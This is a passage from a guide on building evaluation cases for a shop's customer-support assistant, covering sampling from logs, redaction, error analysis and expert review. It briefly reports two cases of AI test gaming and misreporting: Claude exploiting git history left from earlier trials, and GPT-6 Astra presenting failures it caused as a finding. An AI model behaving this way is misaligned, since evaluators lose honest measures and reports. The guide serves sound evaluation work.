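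An assistant that changes data also needs a test environment that the team can reset between trials. If the first trial leaves a row in the `handoffs` table, the assistant in the second trial may do nothing because it sees that staff already have the request. Leftover data can also raise scores. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the git history (the saved record of changes to the code) from previous trials.

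Reloading the saved database before each trial solves this and also protects the case from changes in the outside world. OSWorld, a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, relied on live websites. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section, which lowered one agent's score there by 28 percentage points.

Anthropic considers it too rigid to check that an agent took its steps in a particular order, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test writer didn't expect. Bercovich likewise wants tests to verify outcomes. The shop's assistant might read the policy before or after it reads the order, and the result should be the same either way.

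Some steps matter regardless of the outcome, though. Anthropic's example record for a refund case requires a call to a tool named `verify_identity`. A refund paid without that call could leave the database in the same final state as one paid properly, so checking only the final state could miss the mistake. A reasonable rule is to check a step only when skipping it would be wrong even if the outcome were correct.

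### Record formats in current tools

A team can keep its cases in a plain file like the one above and convert them for whichever tool it uses. The tools divide the same information differently and use conflicting terms for it. In Inspect, a case is a "sample" and a runnable evaluation is a "task", but in Harbor a "task" is a single case.

The comparison below draws on UK AISI's *inspect_ai.dataset*, Harbor's *Task Structure* and OpenAI's *Getting started with datasets*.

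| Part of the record | Inspect | Harbor | OpenAI datasets (retired) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | `input`, as text or a list of messages | `instruction.md` | Input columns, combined with a prompt |
| Starting state | `sandbox`, `files` and `setup` | `environment/` folder | Tools attached to the prompt |
| Expected behaviour | `target` | Built into the tests | Ground-truth columns |
| Scoring rule | A scorer, set outside the sample | `tests/test.sh` | Graders added to the dataset |
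| Reference solution | No field of its own | `solution/` folder, optional | No field of its own |
| Reason, tags, author | `description` and `metadata` | `description`, `keywords`, `authors` and `metadata` | Extra columns |

Inspect recently added a `description` field to its format for a short statement of what the agent has to do in the case. The `target` field can hold one answer, a list of answers or a passage of text for a model judge, which covers the first three forms of expected behaviour. Prohibitions usually need a custom scorer, so a team can store each case's checks in `metadata` and write one scorer that reads them.

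Harbor's format, which replaced the original Terminal-Bench format, is also current. According to Harbor's *Differences from Terminal-Bench*, the old format put the instruction inside a configuration file and relied on code outside the task to turn test output into a pass or fail. Its layout also led some authors to copy the tests accidentally into the agent's environment. Harbor now adds the tests at grading time, and each task's own test script writes the score. Each case needs an instruction, a configuration file, an environment definition and a test script, so the shop's 40 cases would take at least 160 files, many of them for one-line questions. The format makes more sense for agents that write code or edit files.

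OpenAI's datasets were tables with one case per row, plus columns for the model's output, a rating and written feedback. They were part of its Evals platform, which OpenAI made read-only and scheduled for shutdown on 30 November 2026. Tutorials that start there are out of date. OpenAI (2026) recommends moving to Promptfoo, an open-source tool that keeps prompts, cases and checks in a configuration file alongside the product's code. Teams following its migration guide recreate each evaluation by hand and revalidate the graders before relying on them.

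The shop would lose little in such a move, because its records are in a file it controls. It does need to guard against typing errors, since a program may ignore a field it doesn't recognise. If someone typed `must_nto`, a grader that reads that block could miss both prohibitions without warning. An evaluation tool for Drupal, the website software, prevents this by rejecting any file with an unknown field name, and a short script could do the same for the shop's 40 records.

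## Taking cases from user logs

Sixteen of the shop's 40 cases come from logs, the stored records of customers' messages and how each conversation went. Logs contain wording that nobody on the team would think of, and they are the only source that shows how often customers ask for each thing. The team collects the raw inputs, removes personal data and duplicates, sorts the rest by intent, then reads a sample and turns some of the transcripts into cases. A product with no users has to start from invented inputs, but the shop can at least use the messages its support desk already receives.

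### Getting the inputs as the model received them

NVIDIA's *Design a customer evaluation*, a guide for people who test a customer's system, recommends asking at the start for the raw inputs exactly as the customer's software sends them to the model. A chat window might show only "Where is my order?", while the model received that question after several pages of instructions and a pasted account summary, with the oldest messages cut to save space. If the cut removed the order number, a test that contains only the question won't reproduce the resulting failure.

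The guide also warns against cleaning the data or removing noisy inputs. If the product gives the model messy scraped documents or awkward prompts, the test should use them unchanged. The aim is to copy real use, which NVIDIA considers much harder than building an ideal system.

Some evidence suggests that tidying cases makes a test easier. In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the first message from each of 178 sessions on a commercial science assistant, word for word and with any attached files. At least two of the three language models acting as judges rated a run fully successful in 50.7% of cases without attachments but only 35.6% with them. The strongest models did almost as well with attachments as without, but all nine did worse on the longest quarter of requests than on the shortest. A team that kept only short messages without attachments would probably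 report a score that overstates how well the model serves its users. No person checked the judges' scores, so the direction of these differences is more reliable than their size.

Logs can also mislabel who wrote what. *RealSWE* (2026) examined requests from a log of coding sessions and found that, in more than half, the text labeled as the user's came from an agent or was wrapping that a tool had added. That left 718 prompts by actual users. The shop should therefore keep the full input for running the case and, separately, the customer's own words for sorting and counting.

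Support-desk messages never went to a model, so the team has no raw input to copy. It can create that input by passing each message through the assistant's own code, which adds the instructions and documents. Customers may write differently to a person than to a chatbot, so the team should replace these cases once it has real chats.

### Consent and personal data

When a team turns a log into a test case, developers can read the customer's message in the test file, each run sends it to the model's provider again, and scoring with a model judge may send it to a second company. The team needs to know whether its agreement with customers allows this before it copies anything.

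Recent projects have relied on different kinds of permission to use logs. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used logs from people who had volunteered to share their chats with a Chinese AI assistant for research and service improvement. *RealClawBench* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) used only the sessions of employees at the organisation running the agent, with approval under its rules for employee data. Brueckner and colleagues relied on terms of service that permit analysis for product research. Their users received no separate notice, and the requests went unredacted to nine outside providers, through services set not to retain them. The shop's logs contain home addresses and complaints about payments, so it would be safer to ask customers for permission, even if that leaves far fewer conversations to choose from.

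When transcripts are too sensitive for the team to read, Husain and Shankar's *AI Evals* recommends first looking for a subset that someone has agreed to share, then working with experts who already have access, and then redacting or editing the transcripts. Synthetic data comes last because it gives only limited evidence about how real users behave.

Redaction needs judgement about what identifies a person. In a test with 85 participants, *RedactionBench* (2026) found that people agreed with the intended answer on 89.4% of mandatory redactions, but on only 47.7% of those that depended on context. A phone number clearly must be removed, but "the vase for the mayor's retirement party" is harder to judge, because it contains no name but could identify the customer in a small town. The team should write down a rule for such details before several people start editing.

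### How hiding an identity can change the difficulty

*On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues, 2026) compares five models' scores on eleven benchmarks before and after names, places and other details were replaced with numbered labels. Every "London" in a text, for example, became the same label. GPT-4o mini went from 62% to 64% on a test of school science but fell from 80% to 32% on a test of answering from supplied documents. Four of the five models improved on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, perhaps because the labels hid names that trigger false associations.

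One question gave yesterday's and today's price of a euro in dollars and asked what had happened. With both prices replaced by labels, the model answered that the euro had fallen, when it had risen. The shop could ruin its coffee-machine case in the same way by changing "$140" to "[AMOUNT]", because the assistant could no longer compare the price with its $100 limit.

The method of replacing details also affects the model's performance. On a test of multi-step reasoning, GPT-4o mini scored 0.70 when each detail was replaced with its own consistent label and 0.52 when every detail was replaced with the same blank. Telling the model that the text was anonymised made no clear difference. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) also found that model judges preferred the answer to the original prompt over the answer to the redacted one about 75% to 80% of the time, although the tests used small models and at most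 50 prompts each. Newer models may handle labels better, but they still can't recover a missing number.

For a shop, realistic substitutes are usually better than labels. Suppose a customer wrote, "hi its Maria Keller order 88213, the mug for my sisters 40th came smashed can i get the 40 back". The team could change the name to Anna Weber and the order number to one in the test database, and leave the rest alone. This keeps the missing apostrophes and the second "40", a price with no currency sign just after a birthday with the same number. A tidy version, such as "I would like a $40 refund for a broken mug", would remove the one thing that makes the message slightly hard to read.

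The team can check a rewrite by running both versions several times each, inside the system that already holds the logs. If the results clearly differ, the rewrite has changed the case. Lv and colleagues rejected cases they could not make safe without altering the meaning, instead of paraphrasing them. They also had people review every case for privacy and audited all 281 again after editing. Software alone would not have been enough, because the tool Deußer and colleagues used found a little over 91% of the details it was meant to replace.

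### Removing duplicates and sorting by intent

Exact duplicates are easy to find. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) converts the user's text to lower case, collapses repeated spaces and deletes exact matches. To catch templates, it also removes conversations whose opening contains a seven-word sequence that occurs more than 100 times in the same source. A small shop's log would need a much lower threshold.

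How the team should handle repeated messages depends on why they repeat. If the software logged one message twice, the second copy is an error the team can delete. If one customer sent the same message three times in five minutes, the team needs only one copy but should record the retries, because they suggest that the first answers didn't help. If 300 customers each typed "Where is my order?", those are 300 real requests. One or two copies are enough for the test set, but the team should record the count, or the shop will underestimate how much of its traffic concerns deliveries.

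One person can sort a few hundred conversations into the four intents in the shop's grid in about an afternoon. For larger logs, a language model can propose a label for each message and a person can check a sample. Messages that don't fit any intent go in an "other" pile, and if that pile grows large, the grid is missing a row. The counts give each intent's share of traffic, which the team will need later to weight its results.

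### Random, stratified and failure-directed samples

The team now has to choose which transcripts to read and which to turn into cases. There are three main ways to draw them.

| Method | How the team draws transcripts | Useful for | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Every conversation has the same chance | Estimating how often something happens | A small sample misses rare requests and failures |
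| Stratified | A set number at random from each group | Seeing every group, however rare | The raw total no longer matches traffic |
| Failure-directed | From complaints, retries, low ratings or unusually long sessions | Finding many failures quickly | Misses failures that leave no signal and says nothing about frequency |

In stratified sampling, each group is called a stratum. The shop's strata are the four intents, and the team draws cases at random from each.

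Failure-directed sampling depends heavily on the signal used to find failures. In 40,000 sessions with the Chinese assistant, Hong and colleagues found only 65 with an explicit dislike, or 0.16%. At that rate, 1,000 of the shop's conversations would contain one or two low ratings. The same sessions contained 199 complaints, 4,773 rephrased questions and 10,337 repeated ones. Retries are much more common than dislikes, but they are less certain evidence of failure, because someone may repeat a question to get a second version of the answer. Hong and colleagues had a language model check the matches that their rules found.

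Even a good signal mostly finds the failures it was designed to find. A customer who gets a polite, confident reply with the wrong delivery date has no reason to complain until the parcel fails to arrive. For this reason, *AI Evals* advises including some random transcripts in every batch.

As an illustration, the shop might read 100 transcripts, with 60 drawn at random within the four intents and 40 chosen because of a retry or complaint. The team needs to mark how it chose each transcript, because only the random ones can be used to estimate how often customers have a particular problem.

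### Why failures alone cannot show how well users are served

Suppose the assistant handles 900 of 1,000 conversations well. The team builds a set from 20 of the 100 bad ones and edits the prompt, and the assistant now passes 12 of the 20. That 60% pass rate covers only conversations that had gone badly, so it doesn't estimate the share of all customers who get good service. The set also contains none of the 900 conversations that went well, so it can't show whether the edit broke any of them.

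One test in *UXBench* is deliberately limited to sessions in which the original reply got explicit negative feedback. The best of 26 models gave a satisfactory reply in 57.1% of its 4,900 cases, as judged by a separate model. The test is useful for comparing models on difficult conversations, but the 43% failure rate is not an estimate of how often the assistant's ordinary users are unhappy.

A set made of logged failures can also show improvement where there was none. Say the assistant gets a certain kind of request wrong on one attempt in five, only because its outputs vary. The log will contain many of these failures, and if the team reruns them without changing anything, about 80% will pass. If the team had edited the prompt in between, it would probably credit the edit. It can avoid this mistake by rerunning the old version several times per case before trying the new one.

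### Weighting the results by traffic

Stratified samples don't have the same problem, as long as the team knows each group's share of traffic. In the following invented example, unrelated to the shop, a team draws four cases at random from each of four groups.

| Group | Share of traffic | Passed | Pass rate | Share × pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 4 of 4 | 100% | 60.00% |
| B | 25% | 3 of 4 | 75% | 18.75% |
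| C | 10% | 2 of 4 | 50% | 5.00% |
| D | 5% | 1 of 4 | 25% | 1.25% |
| **Total** | **100%** | **10 of 16** | **62.5%** | **85.00%** |

The raw pass rate is 10 out of 16, or 62.5%. It gives groups A and D equal weight, although A has twelve times the traffic of D. Multiplying each group's pass rate by its share of traffic and adding the results gives 85%, a better estimate of how often the system serves its users well. Lv and colleagues define a score of this form for their benchmark, although their main leaderboard uses the raw pass rate.

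The weighted figure of 85% is very uncertain, mainly because 60 of its 85 points come from the four cases in group A. If one of those cases had failed, the figure would have been 70%. One more failure in group D would have lowered it by only 1.25 points. Four passes out of four are also weak evidence that the system handles every group A request correctly. A system that handles 70% of such requests correctly would pass all four cases about 24% of the time, and with the other groups unchanged, its true weighted rate would be 67%. True weighted rates from roughly 55% to a little over 90% would fit these results.

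Drawing equal numbers of cases from groups of unequal size makes the estimate of the overall pass rate less precise here. If the pass rates were similar across the groups, these 16 cases would estimate the overall rate only about as precisely as 9 cases drawn purely at random. A team that mainly wants the overall rate should put more of its cases in group A, while a team that wants to find out what is wrong with group D should keep the equal split and treat the 85% as a rough guide.

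Weighting also requires the cases in each group to be drawn at random, because it can't correct for an author who picked the four hardest messages. The traffic shares must be current too, since a shop's shares may be quite different in December than in June.

### How public benchmarks have filtered large logs

Two benchmarks from 2024 made this kind of filtering popular. For *WildBench*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) started with a million chats between people and chatbots. They removed messages under 10 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) or over 3,000, conversations of more than five turns, non-English text, toxic content and near-duplicates. They kept only the last conversation from each device. Three language models then rated the difficulty of the remaining tasks, and the researchers dropped any that all three rated easy. They drew 1,500 from the rest, keeping roughly the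 original mix of categories, and 1,024 remained after human review.

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built Arena-Hard from 200,000 prompts. Software sorted the prompts into 4,000 topics, and a language model scored each prompt on seven qualities, such as being specific and requiring expert knowledge. The researchers discarded low-scoring prompts and topics, then took two prompts from each of 250 topics. When they tested the method on a second log, the model ranking from 250 selected prompts had a rank correlation of 91.5% with people's ranking, against 45.5% for 250 random prompts.

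These filters suit a benchmark meant to tell strong models apart, but they would make the shop's set worse. "Where is my order?" is well under 10 tokens, so WildBench's first rule would delete the shop's most common request, and Arena-Hard would probably discard it as too simple.

Sets from 2026 stay closer to the original traffic. Lv and colleagues built 281 tasks from 76,155 sessions in which an agent used tools. They drew their candidates before filtering for quality, so that the filter couldn't change which kinds of request the benchmark represented, and they reserved a minimum number of places for rare categories. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026) reduced 5,291 tasks from the workplace chats of one AI start-up to 852. Brueckner and colleagues drew 200 sessions at random from about 18,000, then dropped the 22 that at least one model had refused, so their benchmark doesn't cover requests near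 the limits of what models will do.

Every filter removes some kind of request. A small team can work in the same order as Lv and colleagues, drawing the sample first and then noting each transcript it rejects and why. The team will then notice if, for example, 9 of the 12 rejected transcripts came from angry customers.

### Reading the transcripts: error analysis

Error analysis turns transcripts into a list of failure modes with a count for each. Husain and Shankar (2025) describe the steps in *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*.

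1. **Write free notes.** Someone who knows the business reads each transcript and writes down whatever looks wrong from the customer's side. The reader concentrates on the first failure in each transcript, because one early mistake often causes several later ones. If the assistant fetches the wrong order, it may then give the wrong date and refuse a valid refund.
2. **Continue for at least 30 transcripts before a model suggests anything.** After that, a model can search the remaining transcripts for similar problems, and the reader accepts or rejects each suggestion.
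3. **Group the notes into failure modes.** The shop's notes might include "gave the date for her older order" and "refunded the other mug", which both belong under "picks the wrong order".
4. **Count the transcripts in each group.**
5. **Keep reading until new transcripts neither reveal new failure modes nor change existing ones.** This may mean going beyond the 100 that Husain and Shankar set as a minimum.

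The reader doesn't need a scoring rubric before starting. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar et al. (2024) found that people need criteria to grade outputs, but that grading also helps them work out their criteria, an effect the paper calls criteria drift. A reader with a fixed checklist may overlook anything that isn't on it. For example, the shop's assistant might hand every large refund to staff, as the policy requires, and the reader might realise only after several transcripts that customers have to explain the whole problem again to the staff member.

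Notes should cover problems that aren't the model's fault. If the assistant says that a parcel has shipped but can't fetch the tracking link, *AI Evals* recommends recording the missing link anyway. The remedy may be a new feature rather than a test case. The team can work out the cause of each problem after deciding which ones to fix.

The rule about the first 30 transcripts has some experimental support. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label excerpts from community conversations, some with a language model's suggestions and some without. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but people adopted them often enough to change the overall pattern of labels. The model also scored higher when graded against labels made with its suggestions. The participants were crowdworkers choosing from a fixed list of themes, so an expert writing free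 notes about a familiar product may be less easily influenced. Even so, reading 30 transcripts unaided takes little work and shows what the reader notices without a model's suggestions.

OpenAI's *Building resilient prompts using an evaluation flywheel* (2025) teaches much the same method but starts from about 50 transcripts that have already failed. In its example, an assistant for renting apartments offers tour times that aren't available and fails to cancel old appointments, and the person reviewing the transcripts groups both under scheduling. In the guide's hypothetical results, 35% of failures concern scheduling and 10% concern formatting. These percentages help the team decide what to fix first, but because they are shares of failures, they don't show how many renters have trouble booking a tour. The team would need counts from a random sample of all transcripts to estimate that.

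### How likely the reader is to see a rare failure

If a failure occurs in a share *f* of conversations and the team reads *n* of them at random, the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

Each transcript has a 1 − *f* chance of not containing the failure. The chance that none of *n* transcripts contains it is therefore (1 − *f*)ⁿ, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

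| Failure occurs in | 30 transcripts | 100 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| 3% of conversations | 60% | 95% |
| 1% of conversations | 26% | 63% |

One hundred transcripts are therefore enough to find most problems that affect at least 3% of customers. A 1% problem will be absent from them more than a third of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing it requires about 300 transcripts. The formula holds only if the reader recognises the failure every time it appears. If the reader spots a 3% failure only half the time, the chance of catching it in 100 transcripts drops from 95% to 78%.

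Reading within one stratum makes its failures much easier to find. Suppose refunds make up a quarter of conversations and the assistant mishandles 3% of them, which is 0.75% of all conversations. A random sample of 100 conversations would have a 53% chance of including at least one such failure, but a random sample of 100 refund conversations would have a 95% chance. The team might read extra refund transcripts just because wrong refunds are the shop's most expensive mistake.

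It is sensible to stop reading when random transcripts no longer reveal new failure modes, but others may still exist. If failure modes that the reader has never seen still affected 5% of conversations in total, a run of 20 random transcripts would include none of them 36% of the time. It takes a run of about 60 to bring that chance below 5%.

Some serious failures are too rare to find reliably by reading a random sample of conversations. If the assistant reveals another customer's address once in 5,000 conversations, a team that reads 100 has about a 2% chance of seeing it. The team should search the whole log for similar failures, for instance by pulling every conversation in which the assistant opened an order from a different account, and write a test case even if the search finds nothing.

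### Turning a transcript into a case

The team now fills the 16 places in the "typical" column of its grid. It might take 11 cases from the random part of its reading and 5 from failures it found there or through complaints. The `source` field should record which group each case belongs to, since only the random cases can go into a traffic-weighted estimate. Several of the 16 will be requests that the assistant already handles well. The team keeps these as regression cases to see whether a later change breaks them.

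When a test case comes from a long conversation, someone must choose where it starts. Brueckner and colleagues kept only the first message of each session, which is simple and preserves what the user wrote but misses failures that appear later. *Conv-to-Bench* (2026) condenses a whole dialogue into one instruction and a checklist of requirements, including the user's later corrections. This is convenient to score, but it gives the model at the start what the real user took several messages to explain. For a support assistant, it is usually better to copy the conversation up to the message before the failure into `history` and let the assistant continue from there. If the assistant's earlier replies in that history were poor, the case tests whether it can recover, which should be noted in the `reason` field.

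A message such as "Same problem as last time" needs either the earlier conversation or a small rewrite. Lv and colleagues allowed rewrites that filled in such references, as long as they kept the type of task and added no hints about the solution. The shop could change the message to "the handle has come off again, like on my last order", but not to "please check my previous order for a refund", which would tell the assistant what to look up.

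Next, the team fills in the starting state and the refund policy as they stood on the day of the message. If a customer complained 29 days after delivery and the policy allows 30, changing the order's dates without moving the complaint by the same amount could make a valid claim invalid.

The team writes the expected behaviour last, and the logged reply is a poor guide to it because the assistant or employee who wrote the reply may have been wrong. For example, two support-desk transcripts about nearly identical broken mugs might show that one employee sent $40 and the other offered a voucher. Copying either reply would make one employee's habit the standard for the assistant, so someone who knows the policy has to decide which employee was right before the team can use the case.

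## Taking cases from domain experts

Eight of the shop's 40 cases come from its senior support staff, who have seen most of the ways people misapply the refund policy. They have other work to do, so the team should ask them only for what it can't get from the logs.

### What experts know that logs don't show

Logs record customers' questions and the replies they received, but not whether the replies were right. In the example of the two broken mugs, the support team lead may see at once that the voucher was a mistake, or may know that it was correct because the second mug came from a clearance sale, where vouchers are the rule.

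Experts can also spot a costly mistake in a conversation that looks fine. *DAYJOB* (2026) is a set of 50 tax cases from Surge AI, a company that sells expert-written data. In one case, a client who moved out of a condo in August 2024 asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly answered that either date would keep a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit, but it didn't mention that the client would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027. That deadline would matter if the sale fell through and took months to rearrange. The client had no reason to complain, so a search for complaints or retries would miss this conversation. OpenAI advises teams to include such rare but costly situations, inventing them if necessary.

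Every field also has its own standard for good work. In a Microsoft study, *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026) asked nine finance professionals to compare three answers about T-Mobile's profit margin. All nine chose the one with a table of figures, and one said that the approximations in another answer made it seem less reliable. A shop's customer, by contrast, would hardly mind being told that a parcel will arrive "around noon".

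Experts are a poor source for how often each kind of case occurs, because they remember the dramatic cases best. The team should estimate frequencies from its random sample of logs.

### An interview script

Asking experts about particular events usually works better than asking them to "write some test cases", which may well produce general advice such as "be careful with large refunds". The psychologist John Flanagan described an interview method based on such events, the critical incident technique, in 1954. The script below is for an hour with the shop's support lead. One person asks the questions and another takes notes.

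1. "Tell me about the last time a new colleague got this wrong." A new colleague has read the policy but has little experience, which is roughly the assistant's position.
2. "What did the customer write, and what did the order record show?" The answer supplies the input and the starting state. If the original message still exists, the team should use that instead of the lead's memory of it.
3. "What did your colleague do, and why did it seem reasonable?" This gives the tempting mistake, which goes under `must_not`.
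4. "What should have happened, and where is that written down?" If it isn't written anywhere, the assistant can't know it either, and the team should add it to the policy before testing it.
5. "What is the smallest change to the story that would change your answer?" This often produces a second case that looks almost the same as the first.
6. "Which mistake has cost us the most, even if it happened only once?"
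7. "Which requests do you check yourself before anyone replies?"
8. "Both of these replies make the right decision. Which would you be unhappy to send, and why?"
9. "Who on your team would answer any of these differently?"

Suppose the lead remembers a customer who ordered two $95 lamps, one of which arrived broken. A new colleague saw "order arrived damaged" and refunded the whole $190, when the right refund was $95. Asked for the smallest change that would alter the right response, the lead says that if both lamps had been broken, the $190 refund would have exceeded the assistant's $100 limit and the request should have gone to staff. Perhaps ten minutes of conversation has given the team two cases and a specific mistake to check for.

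If every story is about refunds, the interviewer can repeat the first question for each row of the coverage grid. Holding back the team's own examples until the end also helps, since the lead may otherwise offer variations on them.

### Writing, correcting or comparing

The team also needs the expected behaviour for each situation collected in the interview. There are three common ways to get it from an expert.

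| Method | What the expert does | Works well for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing from scratch | Writes the input and the right response | Situations that nobody else knows about | Slow, and the expert may leave out details that a test needs |
| Correcting drafts | Edits what an early version of the system produced | Facts and decisions with a clear right answer | The expert may accept a plausible mistake |
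| Comparing candidates | Picks the best of several responses and suggests changes | Style, structure and completeness | The best response may still be wrong |

Writing answers from scratch takes the most time, especially for long documents. Ling and colleagues estimate that writing one answer in their field takes two to four hours, while comparing three answers takes less than five minutes. A refund reply takes a few minutes to write, so the shop would save much less time by not writing replies from scratch.

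In a guide, OpenAI illustrates the correction method with a hypothetical company that wants to automate its checks on expense receipts. The team builds a rough first version, runs real receipts through it and asks the accountants to correct the output. OpenAI assumes the accountants have little time, so the team starts with a few examples that cover a broad range of receipts. OpenAI also suggests sitting with the accountants as they work, which helps the team choose the next examples.

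One receipt in the guide shows why the expert needs to see every step. The first model misread some prices, so the listed items add up to $48.42 while the subtotal is $50.77. A second model call, which decides whether someone should audit the receipt, reported no arithmetic error. It still correctly recommended an audit, because the receipt was over $50 and unrelated to travel. An accountant who saw only that decision would have approved it, and the misread prices would have gone into the set as correct.

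Drafts can also influence the person correcting them, as Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara found when people labelled text while seeing a model's suggestions. A simple precaution is to have the expert state the right decision before seeing the draft.

Comparing answers works better for judging quality than for checking facts. Suppose three drafts for the $140 coffee machine all offer $100 now and $40 later. The support lead might pick the politest one, although all three break the policy. Ling and colleagues let participants choose one of three answers or mark them "about the same", but gave them no way to reject all three. The shop's form should have a "none of these" option.

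For its 8 cases, the shop would do best to combine the methods. In the interview, the lead describes the situation and gives the decision. An engineer then drafts the record, and the lead corrects it. The team can use side-by-side comparison only for the few cases where tone or clarity matters.

### Microsoft's study of expert criticism

Ling and colleagues give the most detailed recent evidence on the comparison method, which they call SME-C, for Subject Matter Expert Critique. They wrote 520 questions about publicly traded companies and had three chat models with web access answer each one. They recruited 411 finance professionals, assigned each of them 10 questions and paid $15 for a session of 20 to 30 minutes. For every question, participants chose the best answer on content, on format and overall, wrote what they liked and would change, and said whether the question was relevant to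 their job.

This produced 3,853 critiques in 21 days of collection. Payments totaled at most $6,165, or about $1.60 per critique, before the recruitment platform's fees.

Participants' suggested improvements averaged 12 words, and almost a third were blank or no longer than five words. In the first round, participants most often asked for better section headings, summaries or tables, and sources. Ling and colleagues turned the feedback into five criteria: depth, clarity and brevity, structure, summaries and comparison tables, and citations. They more or less admit that a team could have guessed most of these without a survey, but the survey shows that the same points came up across many people and questions.

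A language model then rewrote the answers from the second, larger round in two ways. In critique-based refinement, it used a summary of the experts' comments. In vote-based refinement, it was given the answer the experts had preferred and the one they had not, and had to infer why.

To test the results, 100 other professionals rated the experts' original favourite answers to 50 questions and the two rewrites of each, without knowing which version was which.

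| | Original favourite | Critique-based | Vote-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating out of 10 | 6.87 | 7.33 | 7.29 |
| Median rating | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Questions on which it rated highest | 18 of 50 | 22 of 50 | 10 of 50 |

The gains of 0.46 and 0.42 points are statistically significant but small, less than a quarter of the ratings' standard deviation of about 2 points. The original answer also had the highest rating on more than a third of the questions. The two methods did not differ significantly on average, so the written comments added little beyond the votes. Critique-based rewrites seemed better organised and seemed to have more relevant detail, while vote-based rewrites seemed better at cutting text. One vote-based rewrite reduced a rambling answer from 1,643 words to 478.

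Weak answers gained up to 4 points, while those already rated 9 or 10 lost 2.2 points on average. Ling and colleagues reasonably conclude that only the weaker answers are worth rewriting, but chance probably exaggerates the pattern. Each question had about ten ratings, and an original answer that happened to get unusually low ones would look improved after almost any rewrite.

The method has several limits. Ling and colleagues call their participants "semi-expert" because they chose people who regularly read or write business briefs, not specialists in accounting or valuation. The participants judged how useful the answers were, and nobody systematically checked the figures. A rewrite can add invented facts, so Ling and colleagues recommend the method for judging communication but not, without further checks, for tasks that need exact facts. That caution applies to most of the shop's checks,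 which concern a date or a payment. The validation also used only the 50 questions on which the experts had agreed most. It included no answers written by experts, so it shows that criticism can improve a model's answers, but not that the improved answers are as good as an expert's.

The study gives little guidance on small sets. Each question received between 3 and 11 critiques, so one person's odd opinion could be outvoted. In the first round, a single answer won more than 60% of the votes on only 25 of 101 questions, which makes one expert's preference a weak guide to what other experts would prefer. The shop can use the five-minute format, but it can't assume that 8 cases from one support lead will be as reliable as criteria drawn from hundreds of people.

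### What a small team can copy from HealthBench and GDPval

OpenAI built two much larger sets with experts in 2025. HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations about health, with scoring criteria from 262 physicians who had practised across 60 countries. The physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation and gave each criterion a value between −10 and 10. A response might earn points for telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance and lose points for recommending a dangerous dose. Another 34 criteria cover especially important behaviour and apply to a conversation only where several physicians agreed that they should.

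GDPval covers 44 occupations, with tasks based on real work products such as legal briefs and engineering plans. Its experts needed at least four years of experience in their occupation and had 14 on average. OpenAI interviewed them, checked their backgrounds and trained them. Each task had at least three human reviews, and five on average. To score a model, other professionals from the same occupation compared its work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which.

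A team with one expert can copy the most useful parts. It can write criteria for each case, including what should count against a response, as the shop does with `must` and `must_not`. It can start from a real piece of work, such as a refund the support lead handled well. It can also ask the lead to compare a reply from the assistant with one from a colleague, without saying which is which. The team can't get five reviews per case, but it can get one by asking a colleague who didn't write the case to answer it using only what the assistant would see. This will expose most missing facts.

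HealthBench also tested whether physicians could improve on model answers. They improved on answers from 2024 models, at least by the benchmark's own criteria, but not on answers from April 2025 models. Models have advanced a good deal since then, so having an expert polish decent drafts may add little for the time it takes. The expert is more useful for deciding what the case should require.

GDPval is still a reference point for newer benchmarks, but Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that it was a mistake to choose its fields by their share of the economy, because the best models will matter far more in some fields than in others. They don't dispute the use of experts. The rival benchmark they are promoting, which covers fields such as chip design and cybersecurity, has 206 tasks from 14 specialist suppliers.

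### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI's set is much closer in size to the shop's, and its experts are the organisation's own staff. The October 2026 round had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model got its own workspace and Google account and about the same background information as a new employee, and had one attempt at each task without human help.

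Epoch graded the work by the standard it applies to its employees, so a score of 100% would mean that staff could hand the task over. Hong and colleagues at Epoch describe even the best score, 65%, as a failure, because a manager would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces if an employee had submitted it. They also warn that the models may have earned their points on the easier criteria. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. On a design task, Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart where an Epoch designer had made a clean, simple one.

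In November, Hong reported results for newer models, again graded by hand. None met the employee standard on any task, but in analysing a data centre, two Claude models reached the level Epoch would expect of a contractor. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, stayed with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a good reason to have a person grade this kind of task.

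The shop could set its standard in the same way, by asking whether the support lead would let a new employee send this reply unchecked. That question ties the score to a decision the lead already makes every week. It also keeps a polite reply that pays the wrong customer from earning most of the marks. Epoch has also removed a basic chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 can usually do it acceptably in one try, and staff now partly automate that step.

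When the same people write the tasks and criteria and grade the work, they may not notice an assumption they all share. Eleven tasks with one attempt each are also too few to separate models whose scores are close.

### When experts disagree

Suppose two of the shop's support staff read a case about a broken $60 vase, and only one of them would refund it. Before deciding who is right, the team should ask each of them which facts and which rule they relied on.

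Two experts who disagree about a case may have imagined different facts. If one assumed that a vase arrived yesterday and the other that it arrived two months ago, the case is badly written because it leaves out the delivery date. Once the author adds the date, the experts will probably agree.

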